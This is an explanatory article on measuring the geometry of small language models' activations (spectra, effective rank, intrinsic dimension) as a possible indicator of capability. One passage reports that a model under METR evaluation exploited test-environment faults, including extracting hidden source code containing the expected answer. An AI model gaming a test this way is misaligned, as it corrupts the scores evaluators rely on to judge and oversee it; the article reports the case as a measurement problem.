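# Geometric structure in the activations of small language models as an indicator of capability

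## What activations are and why their shape might show what a model can do

As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word at every layer of its network. A list of 64 numbers can be treated as a point in a 64-dimensional space, so the activations from a few thousand sentences form a cloud of points. The cloud may be round or flat, smooth or lumpy, spread over many directions or squeezed into a few. Activation geometry is the study of that shape. If the shape changes in a regular way with what a model can do, researchers could estimate a model's ability from its activations instead of inferring it from its answers. Small language models, with at most a few hundred million adjustable numbers, are well suited to testing this idea because researchers can check the estimate.

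### From a sentence to a table of numbers

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, a model that receives "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A model generates text by drawing a word from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it computes with, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next at each point in a large body of text.

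*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) uses the unfinished sentence "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for" to show how much a good guess requires. The next word should fit the grammar and be something to eat, which depends on a link between hunger and food. Training only rewards good predictions and never mentions hunger as a topic, so whatever the network computes about Jack has to exist as numbers somewhere between the input and the output.

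Those numbers are easy to locate. Suppose each word and the comma is one token, which makes nine tokens, and suppose the model is 64 numbers wide and has eight layers (Eldan and Li trained one of this size). The model first looks up a fixed vector of 64 numbers for each token. Each layer then does two things. An operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network transforms each token's vector by itself. This design is the transformer, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) stress in their chapter on it that both operations add their output to the vector that was already there. The running vector for a token is its residual stream, a view that comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After layer $\ell$ it is simply a sum:

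$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \Delta^{(1)} + \dots + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the looked-up vector and $\Delta^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ added. The looked-up vector for "for" is the same in "looking for" and "thanks for". Eight layers later the two vectors can differ greatly, because attention may have added information from "hungry". At the end, the model multiplies the last vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

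This one sentence produces 9 × 9 vectors, or 5,184 numbers, counting the starting vectors and the output of each layer. Researchers usually study one layer and one position at a time, such as the last token after layer five. Running a thousand different sentences and stacking the resulting vectors gives an activation matrix with 1,000 rows, one per sentence, and 64 columns, one per coordinate.

### Variance, covariance and eigenvalues

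A cloud of activations is easier to picture in two dimensions than in 64, and two are enough to show all the concepts. Suppose four sentences gave the activations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose mean is (0, 0).

The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from the mean. For the first coordinate that is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the second gives 5 as well. The covariance is the average product of the two coordinates' deviations: (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the two coordinates tend to be large together. The covariance matrix holds all of this in one place:

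$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The principal directions show that the cloud is long and thin along the diagonal, which neither variance shows. The first principal direction is the line along which the points spread the most, here the diagonal through (1, 1), and the second is the line at right angles to it. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue. Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is nine times (1, 1), so the first eigenvalue is 9. The second is 1. They sum to 10, the same as the two original variances, so the diagonal accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance.

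Eigenvalues are more useful than the raw coordinates because they don't change when the cloud is rotated. Turning the cloud by 45 degrees changes the variances to 9 and 1 and the covariance to zero, but the eigenvalues stay the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes, so rotating it, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The seventeenth of the 64 numbers therefore need not mean anything by itself, and a sensible geometric measure should give the same value before and after such a rotation.

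The 64-wide model's covariance matrix is 64 by 64 and has 64 eigenvalues, which form the spectrum when sorted from largest to smallest. The cloud of points is round if the spectrum is flat, while a steep spectrum means that a few directions hold nearly all the variance. One summary of the spectrum is effective rank, a single number that estimates how many directions are in use. The number of points also limits the spectrum. Nine points can spread in at most eight directions around their mean, whatever the model, so a single short sentence would reveal little about a 64-dimensional space.

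### Why the shape might have something to do with ability

The argument is that a network has to reproduce some of the structure of text to predict it well. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a programme statement from a company that studies the internals of networks, gives the months of the year as an example. Neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, training favours any arrangement that captures this similarity efficiently, and the activations for the twelve months end up on a loop. Goodfire also trained a small network to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The internal vectors lay along a curve, ordered by the car's position. Moving a vector along the curve made the predicted car move smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images.

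The shape can be real, and in the car example the network depends on it. A loop of months shows that a model has learned their order, but we need further evidence to conclude that the model can work out which month comes four after November.

Another argument is that a model that keeps track of more things should spread its activations over more directions. All of a model's layers pass information through the same residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare its dimensions to memory or bandwidth, because different layers can keep different information in separate sets of directions, called subspaces. In models with a wide residual stream, they found that the looked-up token vectors occupy a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for what the layers compute. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) likewise treats token vectors and learned features as drawing on the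 same limited pool of nearly perpendicular directions, though he describes his method for estimating the pool's size as a heuristic.

Width affects ability, at least by setting an upper limit. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 grade story completions out of ten. Among models with twelve layers, the grade for consistency with the story's beginning rose from 4.75 at width 64 to 7.20 at width 128. But width is a design choice that anyone can look up. A geometric test would have to measure a separate quantity, the number of directions a trained model actually uses. Their results also give a reason to doubt that a single number could cover every ability. The 64-wide model got none of the factual prompts right yet kept track of the context several times, while a model with only one layer did the reverse.

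### Behaviour, performance and capability

Behaviour is what a model does on a given prompt. Performance is its score on a test, under the prompts, sampling settings and marking rules the tester chose. Capability is what the model can do under the best elicitation anyone has tried, where elicitation means prompting or light fine-tuning meant to bring out an ability the model already has. People often use the three words interchangeably. This causes few problems with a well-designed test and a cooperative model, but it can mislead when the three differ.

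A low score can understate a model's ability because of the test's format or the sampling settings. One of Eldan and Li's models, with 2.5 million parameters, continues "Alice was so tired when she got back home so she went" with "to bed". It would probably fail a multiple-choice question about the same fact, because it was trained only on children's stories and has never seen a quiz. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the question format works on larger models because their training text is full of questions followed by answers. Eldan and Li also noticed that the same model, given the same prompt, wrote slightly worse stories when they made its choice of words more random. Elhage and colleagues remark that creators and users routinely discover new capabilities in a large model years after its training.

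Scores can also be too high, or ambiguous to the point of being useless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a striking case on 26 June. It was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Everything then depended on how METR marked such runs:

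| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The same model, on the same tasks, appears more than twenty times as capable under one marking rule as under another. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the largest figure is far beyond the range METR tested. METR considers none of the three numbers robust and notes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

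An indicator that does not depend on the model's answers would be useful in such a case, but researchers would first have to validate it on models whose true capabilities they can determine.

### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The claim that geometry indicates capability comes in two strengths, and evidence for the weak one often passes for evidence for the strong one.

The weak hypothesis is that geometry correlates with ability. It predicts that some geometric measure rises or falls with the score on a task, across a set of models or across the checkpoints (saved copies) of one training run, and that the relation also holds for models not used to find it. This prediction is easy to satisfy. Eldan and Li found that all of GPT-4's grades rise as the prediction error on unseen text falls, so anything that tracks this error will correlate with grammar, creativity and consistency, as will the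 number of training steps. To be useful in practice, the geometric measure has to rank models correctly even when they have the same size and prediction error.

The strong hypothesis is that the geometry of a model's activations shows abilities that its behaviour does not. Suppose two models do equally badly on a test, but only one has the activation structure associated with the ability being tested. The hypothesis predicts that better prompts or light fine-tuning will raise that model's score much more than the other's. It also predicts that during training the geometry changes before the ability becomes visible, and that this order holds across runs with different random starting weights. The hypothesis fails if a model has the structure but does not perform the task under any elicitation method, or if it performs the task without the structure.

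Evidence for the weak hypothesis cannot establish the strong one, however much there is. The indicator is needed only where test scores reflect ability poorly, and a correlation found where they reflect it well is little evidence about those cases.

### Why small models, and which ones

Testing both hypotheses requires many models, with known training data and a record of how each one developed. Outside researchers have none of these for the largest commercial systems. A small transformer costs so little that one person can train dozens, vary their width or training data, and keep every checkpoint.

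TinyStories is the best-known testbed for ordinary language. Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and required each story to include three randomly chosen words so that the stories would vary. Models with fewer than ten million parameters, trained on these stories, can write several paragraphs of fluent English. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and a far broader training set, does worse on many of the same prompts. Eldan and Li's models of up to 35 million parameters each take at most 30 hours to train on one GPU.

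Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59 per cent of the stories in the dataset. Activations from near-identical openings will probably cluster together whatever the model's abilities. Their replacement dataset, SimpleStories, has more varied stories, about two million each in English and Japanese, labelled by topic, theme, style and narrative feature. To check what the activations contain, the team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict these labels. For all but the smallest model, the probes did clearly better than GPT-4o-mini did from the text of the stories. The comparison is a little uneven because the probes were trained for the task and GPT-4o-mini was not. It also tests only what information the activations contain, and a model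 may not use all of it.

Artificial tasks remove the vagueness that stories leave about what counts as an ability. A researcher can train a small transformer only on addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face, or only on sequences from a known grammar, so a rule determines the right answer to every input. However, these tasks are less like real language, where a model has to do many things at once.

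In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released a suite of 16 models in eight sizes. Half were trained on a public text collection called the Pile and half on a version without near-duplicates. Within each half, all sizes saw the same data in the same order. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints from across training, ten of them from the first 512 steps, when the network changes fastest. *Hidden Holes* (2024), a study of the topology of activations (such as loops and holes in the cloud they form), uses the Pythia models because of these checkpoints.

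| Testbed | Parameters | Width | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | about 1 to 80 million | 64 to 1,024 | varying width and depth cheaply |
| SimpleStories | 1.25 to 35 million | 128 to 512 | labelled text, known topics and styles |
| Artificial tasks | the researcher's choice | the researcher's choice | abilities with an exact definition |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 512 to 5,120 | following a model through training |

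Finke and colleagues point out that TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters counting its token embeddings, so the parameter count in its name is not comparable to those in the names of their own models.

In the Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues found that task accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had occurred in the training data after about 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training. This happened in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more and was largely absent from the smaller ones. A geometric indicator that works at 30 million parameters may well miss changes of this kind, and the only way to find out is to test it on the larger models.

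## Choosing the models, the capability and the activations

A geometric test compares a measurement of each model's activations with a measurement of what the model can do. Many errors in such tests come from choices researchers make before they take either measurement: which models to use, what counts as having the capability, and which activations to collect.

### One run, many sizes or many seeds

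To find out whether geometry changes before an ability appears, researchers have to follow a single model through training with closely spaced checkpoints, especially early on. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of 405,000 to 151 million parameters on eight artificial tasks, such as sorting and addition, and planned a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps. However, almost everything in a network changes during training, so unrelated quantities can correlate strongly, and even 200 checkpoints from one run are not independent samples.

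Comparing models of many sizes shows whether an indicator found in small models also works in larger ones. But the comparison is weak evidence that geometry and ability are linked, because wider models have more dimensions available and usually score better too. Varying the training data at a fixed size avoids this problem. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) released 1,050 models covering 25 training datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds (the random numbers that fix a model's starting weights and the order of its data). Each size therefore includes 25 models of equal width whose scores differ because of their training data, though some of the differences are noise. At a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two percentage points of accuracy for some datasets.

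Training many models of one size from different random seeds is the cleanest way to test whether geometry tracks ability rather than size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 seeds at each size on addition, then tested the models on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and one that failed. In another experiment they trained 80 seeds to turn statements into questions ("My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?"), using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On sentences that separate the two rules, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. When the team retrained part of a pretrained model 80 times, scores on a multiple-choice exam formed clusters but the training loss did not. An indicator that sorts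 such runs correctly therefore provides information that size and training loss do not.

In the same experiments, some addition models succeeded with as few as three layers, but the typical run succeeded only at larger sizes. A single run per size could therefore easily suggest that a small model lacks the capacity for a task it can learn. The main objection to running many seeds is the compute required. An addition run takes up to six hours on one GPU, so 200 seeds can take 1,200 GPU-hours for each size.

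### Accuracy, log-probability and the threshold

To define a capability, researchers must choose a task, a score and a threshold. For example, they might say a model can do two-digit addition if it gets at least 50 per cent of answers exactly correct. The two usual scores are accuracy and log-probability. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it can improve while every answer is still wrong.

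The choice between measuring accuracy and measuring the probabilities underneath it was central to a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness might be a mirage. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that accuracy jumps while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

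Accuracy on whole answers can jump even when the model improves steadily on each token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, given that the earlier ones are right. It gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, accuracy rises from 0.1 to 11 per cent, and a further rise in $p$ to 0.95 takes accuracy to 60 per cent. The log-probability of the whole answer, $10 \log p$, has no such jump.

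Wei and colleagues had already noticed that log-probability improved while accuracy stayed near chance. But on three multiple-choice tasks they found that the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together until a certain scale, where they separated and accuracy rose. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that the probability of the correct option is therefore the wrong score for multiple choice, because it doesn't measure whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. They criticize the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the truth, for a similar reason. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option a quarter has 0.75. Halving the score counts as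 a large improvement, but both models ignore the question and neither has learned to answer it.

Later evidence supports a middle position, that only some jumps in capability are artefacts of scoring. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that for some tasks, including modular arithmetic, the jump does not depend on the score. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and their runs still formed two clusters, those that had learned the rule and those that had not.

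Log-probability is still useful for small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues used small models to predict which dataset would produce the best billion-parameter model, and likelihood-based scores worked at least as well as accuracy. In five of the ten tasks, the best predictor at small scales was the raw probability of the correct answers, with no penalty for probability placed on wrong ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) suggests this is because a model that cannot solve a problem can still follow an expert's worked solution token by token. These results do not contradict Du and colleagues. Raw probability may predict what a larger model will do, but the present model can be shown to have a capability only if it assigns more probability to right answers than to wrong ones.

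For a geometric test, the choice can reverse the result. Billa asked how often effective rank (the number of directions in use) reached its lowest point before the model acquired a hard task (addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication). For the model with 85 million parameters, the answer depended on the definition of "acquired":

| Definition of acquiring the task | Typical accuracy at that point | Cases in which the geometric change came first |
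|---|---|---|
| Log-probability 25% of the way to its final value | 0–10% | 0% |
| Log-probability 50% of the way | 0–15% | 22% |
| Log-probability 75% of the way | 30–65% | 78% |
| Log-probability 90% of the way | 50–90% | 100% |
| Sustained accuracy of at least 50% | 50% or more | 89% |

Billa chose accuracy because a model that is right a tenth of the time cannot yet do the task. That is reasonable, but a threshold that the model reaches late makes it easy for any earlier event to count as a precursor. Researchers should fix the threshold before looking at the geometry and also report the result at several other thresholds.

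The threshold must also be well above chance. Billa used 50 per cent for every task, including parity, where the only answers are "odd" and "even" and guessing scores about 50 per cent. On the task of comparing two random two-digit numbers, always answering "less" scores about 49 per cent. At three of the five model sizes, accuracy on this task was also 49 per cent at the last checkpoint before Billa counted it as acquired. For tasks like these, 75 per cent would be a safer threshold.

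### What to check the indicator against

Researchers who check an indicator only against behaviour face a circularity problem, because they cannot show that it detects anything beyond behaviour. If an indicator agrees perfectly with the test scores of fifty models, it adds no information to those scores. If a fifty-first model has the expected geometry but a low score, either the indicator has found a hidden ability or it is wrong, and researchers cannot tell which from the score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before fine-tuning.

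The solution is to find hidden abilities by other means and check whether the geometry predicted them. The simplest method is to use an easier test format. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on tasks including grammar. In one version, they asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the other, they checked whether it gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Comparing the probabilities generally gave better results, and the advantage was larger in smaller models. They found a similar pattern for word prediction and analogies, though the Pythia models were an exception in several comparisons. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the easier formats also revealed abilities at earlier training checkpoints. So if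 geometry appears to change before an ability does, researchers should check whether the gap remains with an easier test.

Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, is the next step. Light fine-tuning, a short round of further training on the task, is stronger still. Researchers compute the indicator before fine-tuning, then test whether it predicts how much each score rises among models with equally low starting scores.

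With enough fine-tuning, however, a model will learn the task from scratch. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models showed abilities at a weaker stage of pretraining than prompted models did, and that more fine-tuning data moved the point towards weaker models still. Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model has learned in the process. Their excess description length adds up, over the $n$ training examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer when it first saw it than the finished model predicts new answers:

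$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits. One improves abruptly after five examples and the other after 500. The first has absorbed 5 × (2 − 0.2) = 9 bits and the second 900, so the first probably had most of the ability already.

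*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, in many cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Neither result gives a fixed cut-off between eliciting and teaching for a tiny story model, which may need many examples just to learn what a multiple-choice question looks like. Researchers can set the cut-off for a toy model by fine-tuning a second model whose original training data never contained the task and recording how much data it needs.

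Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, advises researchers to confirm that a model has an ability before studying the geometry of that ability. This advice seems to rule out using geometry as an indicator of capability. He argues that measuring the geometry of an absent ability yields noise, which researchers can easily mistake for a complex or distributed representation. His example is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that he gave syllogisms about invented objects. It drifted into exam questions or computer code instead of drawing the conclusion, though he describes this as an informal check on a few prompts. Before comparing how 14 models represent true and false statements, he measured how many of 200 facts each model could complete correctly.

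The warning is sound, but following it for every model would make the strong hypothesis untestable, because researchers would discard the models whose abilities might be hidden. Vicidomini calls his count of known facts a lower bound, because a model may have learned a fact and still continue the sentence differently. A better rule is to confirm the ability in at least some models, by elicitation if necessary, and to keep those that fail every method as negative examples, since their geometry shows what noise looks like.

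### Which text, which token and which layer

General text is suitable for studying a model's overall quality. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three general text collections. Task prompts work better for questions about one ability, and Billa used 200 examples per task. Every model should receive the same text, because changing the prompts can alter the cloud of activations as much as changing the model.

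Activations are usually taken from the last token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can contain information about the whole input, as Cheng and colleagues point out. In a prompt such as "12+34=", the model computes its answer at the equals sign. One token later, the activation partly reflects the first digit of the answer, because the model has received that digit as input.

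Vicidomini measured how much the choice of token matters. He compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", reading the activation at the full stop, which is the same in both. When he left out the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and a classifier could do slightly better than chance on the looked-up vectors, before the model had computed anything. The advantage of a full probe over a single direction also shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A researcher might have concluded from this that these models store truth along one direction, when the direction mostly reflected which word came last.

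Using all tokens gives many more rows, but rows from the same sentence are not independent and common words dominate the cloud.

The best layer to measure depends on the purpose. Billa's main measurements use the final layer, which is closest to the prediction. Cheng and colleagues studied five models with 32 layers each. In four of them, the intrinsic dimension of the activations (the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface they lie on) was highest roughly between layers 7 and 20. Measuring every layer of a small model takes little compute, but choosing the best one afterwards inflates the result. Vicidomini swapped the true and false labels at random and repeated his search over 29 layers. The best layer still scored 0.588 on average, even though the random labels had no real relation to the activations. Researchers should choose the layer on separate data or fix it in advance.

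### How many examples

If the activation matrix has one row per example, 200 examples cannot give a rank above 200, or 199 after subtracting the mean. This does not matter at width 128, the smallest in Billa's study, but at width 1,024 the measured rank could reach only about a fifth of its possible maximum. The task can set a lower limit. Billa's easiest parity task uses four binary digits, which allow only 16 different inputs, so the last prompt token can have at most 16 different activations, however many examples the researcher draws.

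A study also needs to state what counts as a row. For one Pythia model, Billa reports an effective rank of 520 on 200 text sequences, which is possible only if each sequence supplied several tokens.

Even below the limit, too few examples distort the spectrum. Suppose a cloud in 64 dimensions is perfectly round, with every true eigenvalue equal to 1. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, the eigenvalues measured from $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions spread from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. With 200 examples they run from 0.19 to 2.45, so the round cloud looks 13 times more variable in one direction than in another. With 10,000 examples they run from 0.85 to 1.17. A practical check is to keep doubling the number of examples until the measure stops changing. Cheng and colleagues also divided each collection into five sets of 10,000 sequences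 to see how much their estimates varied between samples.

### Centring and outlier coordinates

Centring means subtracting the average activation from every row. Without it, the leading direction can reflect the cloud's position instead of its shape. The earlier cloud of four points is longest in the direction (1, 1) and has eigenvalues of 9 and 1. If all four points are moved by (10, −10) and not centred, the eigenvalues become 201 and 9, and the leading direction becomes (1, −1), at right angles to the cloud's length. Billa's description of the effective-rank calculation does not mention centring, so someone repeating it should try it both with and without.

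A few very large coordinates can similarly distort the measurements, even after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three coordinates often dominate measures of similarity between activations, and that these are not the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found individual values thousands of times larger than the rest. These values often occur at the first token and barely change with the input. An analysis of all tokens should therefore be repeated without the first token.

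Suppose 63 of 64 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the last has a variance of 400. That one coordinate accounts for 86 per cent of the total variance and, on average, of the squared distance between two points. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation keeps it from dominating, but makes the result depend on the choice of axes. Removing the largest principal direction avoids that problem, but may delete something the model uses. Neither correction is always right, so it is best to report the measure with and without correction.

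A single example can dominate in the same way. When Vicidomini rescaled all his rows to equal length, the direction barely changed in the four models he checked, which suggests that a few large rows had not produced it.

### Untrained models, shuffled text and word frequencies

Testing an untrained model with the same architecture shows how much of the geometry comes from the architecture and input alone. Cheng and colleagues found no mid-layer peak in intrinsic dimension in untrained models, which is good evidence that training creates the peak. The comparison can also expose false positives, as when Billa's probes did well on the number-comparison task even though the model's weights were random, because a probe can learn some answers directly from the input.

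Cheng and colleagues tested whether the geometry depends on meaning and word order by shuffling the tokens in each collection and then drawing sequences as before. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every word but destroys the grammar. The intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer, so word frequencies alone could not explain the peak seen with unshuffled text.

Researchers can check the effect of word frequencies more directly by repeating the measurement on the token embeddings, before the first layer. Any clusters there come from which tokens the sample contains and how often they appear. This could explain a large part of the apparent structure with TinyStories, because its stories have near-identical openings.

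Arithmetic prompts have no natural shuffled version, because the model has never had to process a string like "=2+314". A closer equivalent is a second model trained on the same prompts with the answers randomly reassigned. It receives the same symbols as often as the first model, but has no rule to learn.

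## Measuring how many dimensions the activations use

A residual stream 64 numbers wide has 64 dimensions available, but a trained model may use far fewer. Researchers count the dimensions in use in two ways. Linear measures count the straight directions along which the activations spread, and can be computed from the spectrum alone. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the activations lie, even if that surface bends. The same activations can score about 10 by one method and over 1,000 by the other, so a claim that a model "uses few dimensions" means little without specifying the measure.

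### Effective rank, participation ratio and spectral decay

Every linear measure starts by subtracting the mean row from each row of the activation matrix and computing the singular values of the result, which measure how widely the activations spread along each principal direction. Squaring a singular value and dividing by the number of rows gives the eigenvalue for that direction.

Effective rank treats the spectrum as a set of shares. Divide each value $s_i$ by the total, compute the entropy of the shares, and take the exponential:

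$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

If five directions have equal shares and the others have none, the effective rank is 5. Making those five shares uneven lowers it. Researchers use either singular values or eigenvalues for $s_i$.

The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and needs no logarithms:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

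It also equals 5 for five equal directions. The denominator squares the eigenvalues, so one dominant direction pulls the result towards 1 much more strongly.

The spectral decay exponent, or αReQ, measures how fast the eigenvalues shrink. It is the exponent $\alpha$ in the power law $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th largest eigenvalue. Fitting a straight line to $\log \lambda_i$ against $\log i$ and reversing the sign of its slope gives an estimate of $\alpha$. A flat spectrum has an exponent of 0, and a higher exponent means fewer directions in use. With 64 dimensions, an exponent of 1 puts 21 per cent of the variance in the first direction, and an exponent of 2 puts 61 per cent there. The estimate depends on which eigenvalues the fit includes. The first few may reflect outlier coordinates, and a small sample distorts the last ones badly, so a study should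 state the range it fitted and how closely the points follow the line.

Suppose an activation matrix has singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, from singular values | shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 | 3.36 |
| Effective rank, from their squares | shares of 0.727, 0.182, 0.045 and 0.045 | 2.28 |
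| Participation ratio | 22² ÷ (16² + 4² + 1² + 1²) = 484 ÷ 274 | 1.77 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | running totals of 73%, 91%, 95% and 100% | 4 |
| Spectral decay exponent | slope through four points, too few for real use | 2.16 |

All of these results are correct, and they describe the same cloud. Billa computes effective rank from the singular values. Li and colleagues (2025), who divide language model training into three geometric phases, compute it from the eigenvalues, which is equivalent to using the squared singular values. Their numbers therefore cannot be compared. Squaring lowers the effective rank unless all the shares are equal, but the amount depends on the whole spectrum, so no formula converts one version into the other.

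The choice of measure can reverse which of two models appears to use more dimensions. For example, one model's activations might have one singular value of 10 and sixty of 1, while another's have five equal singular values. The first model has an effective rank of about 50 when computed from the singular values and 9 when computed from their squares, but a participation ratio of only 2.5. The second model scores 5 on all three measures. The safest practice is to publish the whole spectrum of singular values.

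### Linear and intrinsic dimension

A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, shows why the two kinds of dimension differ. One number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on the spring, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. But if the spring has ten turns, a radius of 1 and a height of 2.45, the wire spreads almost equally in three directions, so its effective rank and participation ratio are both about 3. The loop of months that Goodfire described is a simpler case, with one coordinate around the loop and two linear directions.

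Intrinsic dimension can also be larger than the participation ratio. If a cloud with singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has points scattered throughout its volume, its intrinsic dimension is 4, more than double its participation ratio. Directions in which the points vary little add little to the participation ratio, but each adds a full 1 to the intrinsic dimension.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on sampling density. Neighbouring turns of this spring are about 0.25 apart. With 10,000 points along the wire, the nearest neighbours of almost every point are on the same turn, so the cloud looks like a line. With 100 points, many of the nearest neighbours are on the next turn, so it looks more like the surface of a tube, which has two dimensions. Adding a little random noise in every direction would make a very dense sample look three-dimensional.

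### Estimating intrinsic dimension with TwoNN

TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") is a common estimator of how many dimensions activations use. For each point, it computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The ratio is informative because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power $d$. If points are about equally dense around a given point, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second. The probability that the ratio is greater than $\mu$ is therefore the fraction of that ball within a distance of $r_2/\mu$ from the centre:

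$$P(\text{ratio} > \mu) = \mu^{-d}$$

In one dimension, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest neighbour half the time. This happens a quarter of the time in two dimensions and about once in a thousand times in ten. In high-dimensional clouds, the ratio of the two distances is close to 1.

The maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ points, which Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses, is:

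$$\hat{d} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i}$$

For example, if five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the logarithms of those ratios add up to 1.64, which gives a dimension of 5/1.64, or about 3.

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes a version that fits a line instead. It sorts the $n$ ratios from smallest to largest and plots $-\log(1-F_j)$ against $\log \mu_j$, where $F_j = j/n$ is the fraction of ratios up to the $j$-th. It then fits a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the dimension. The largest ratio has to be left out because its $F = 1$ would put it at infinity. The plot takes more work than the formula, but a bend in the points suggests that the density is less even than the method requires.

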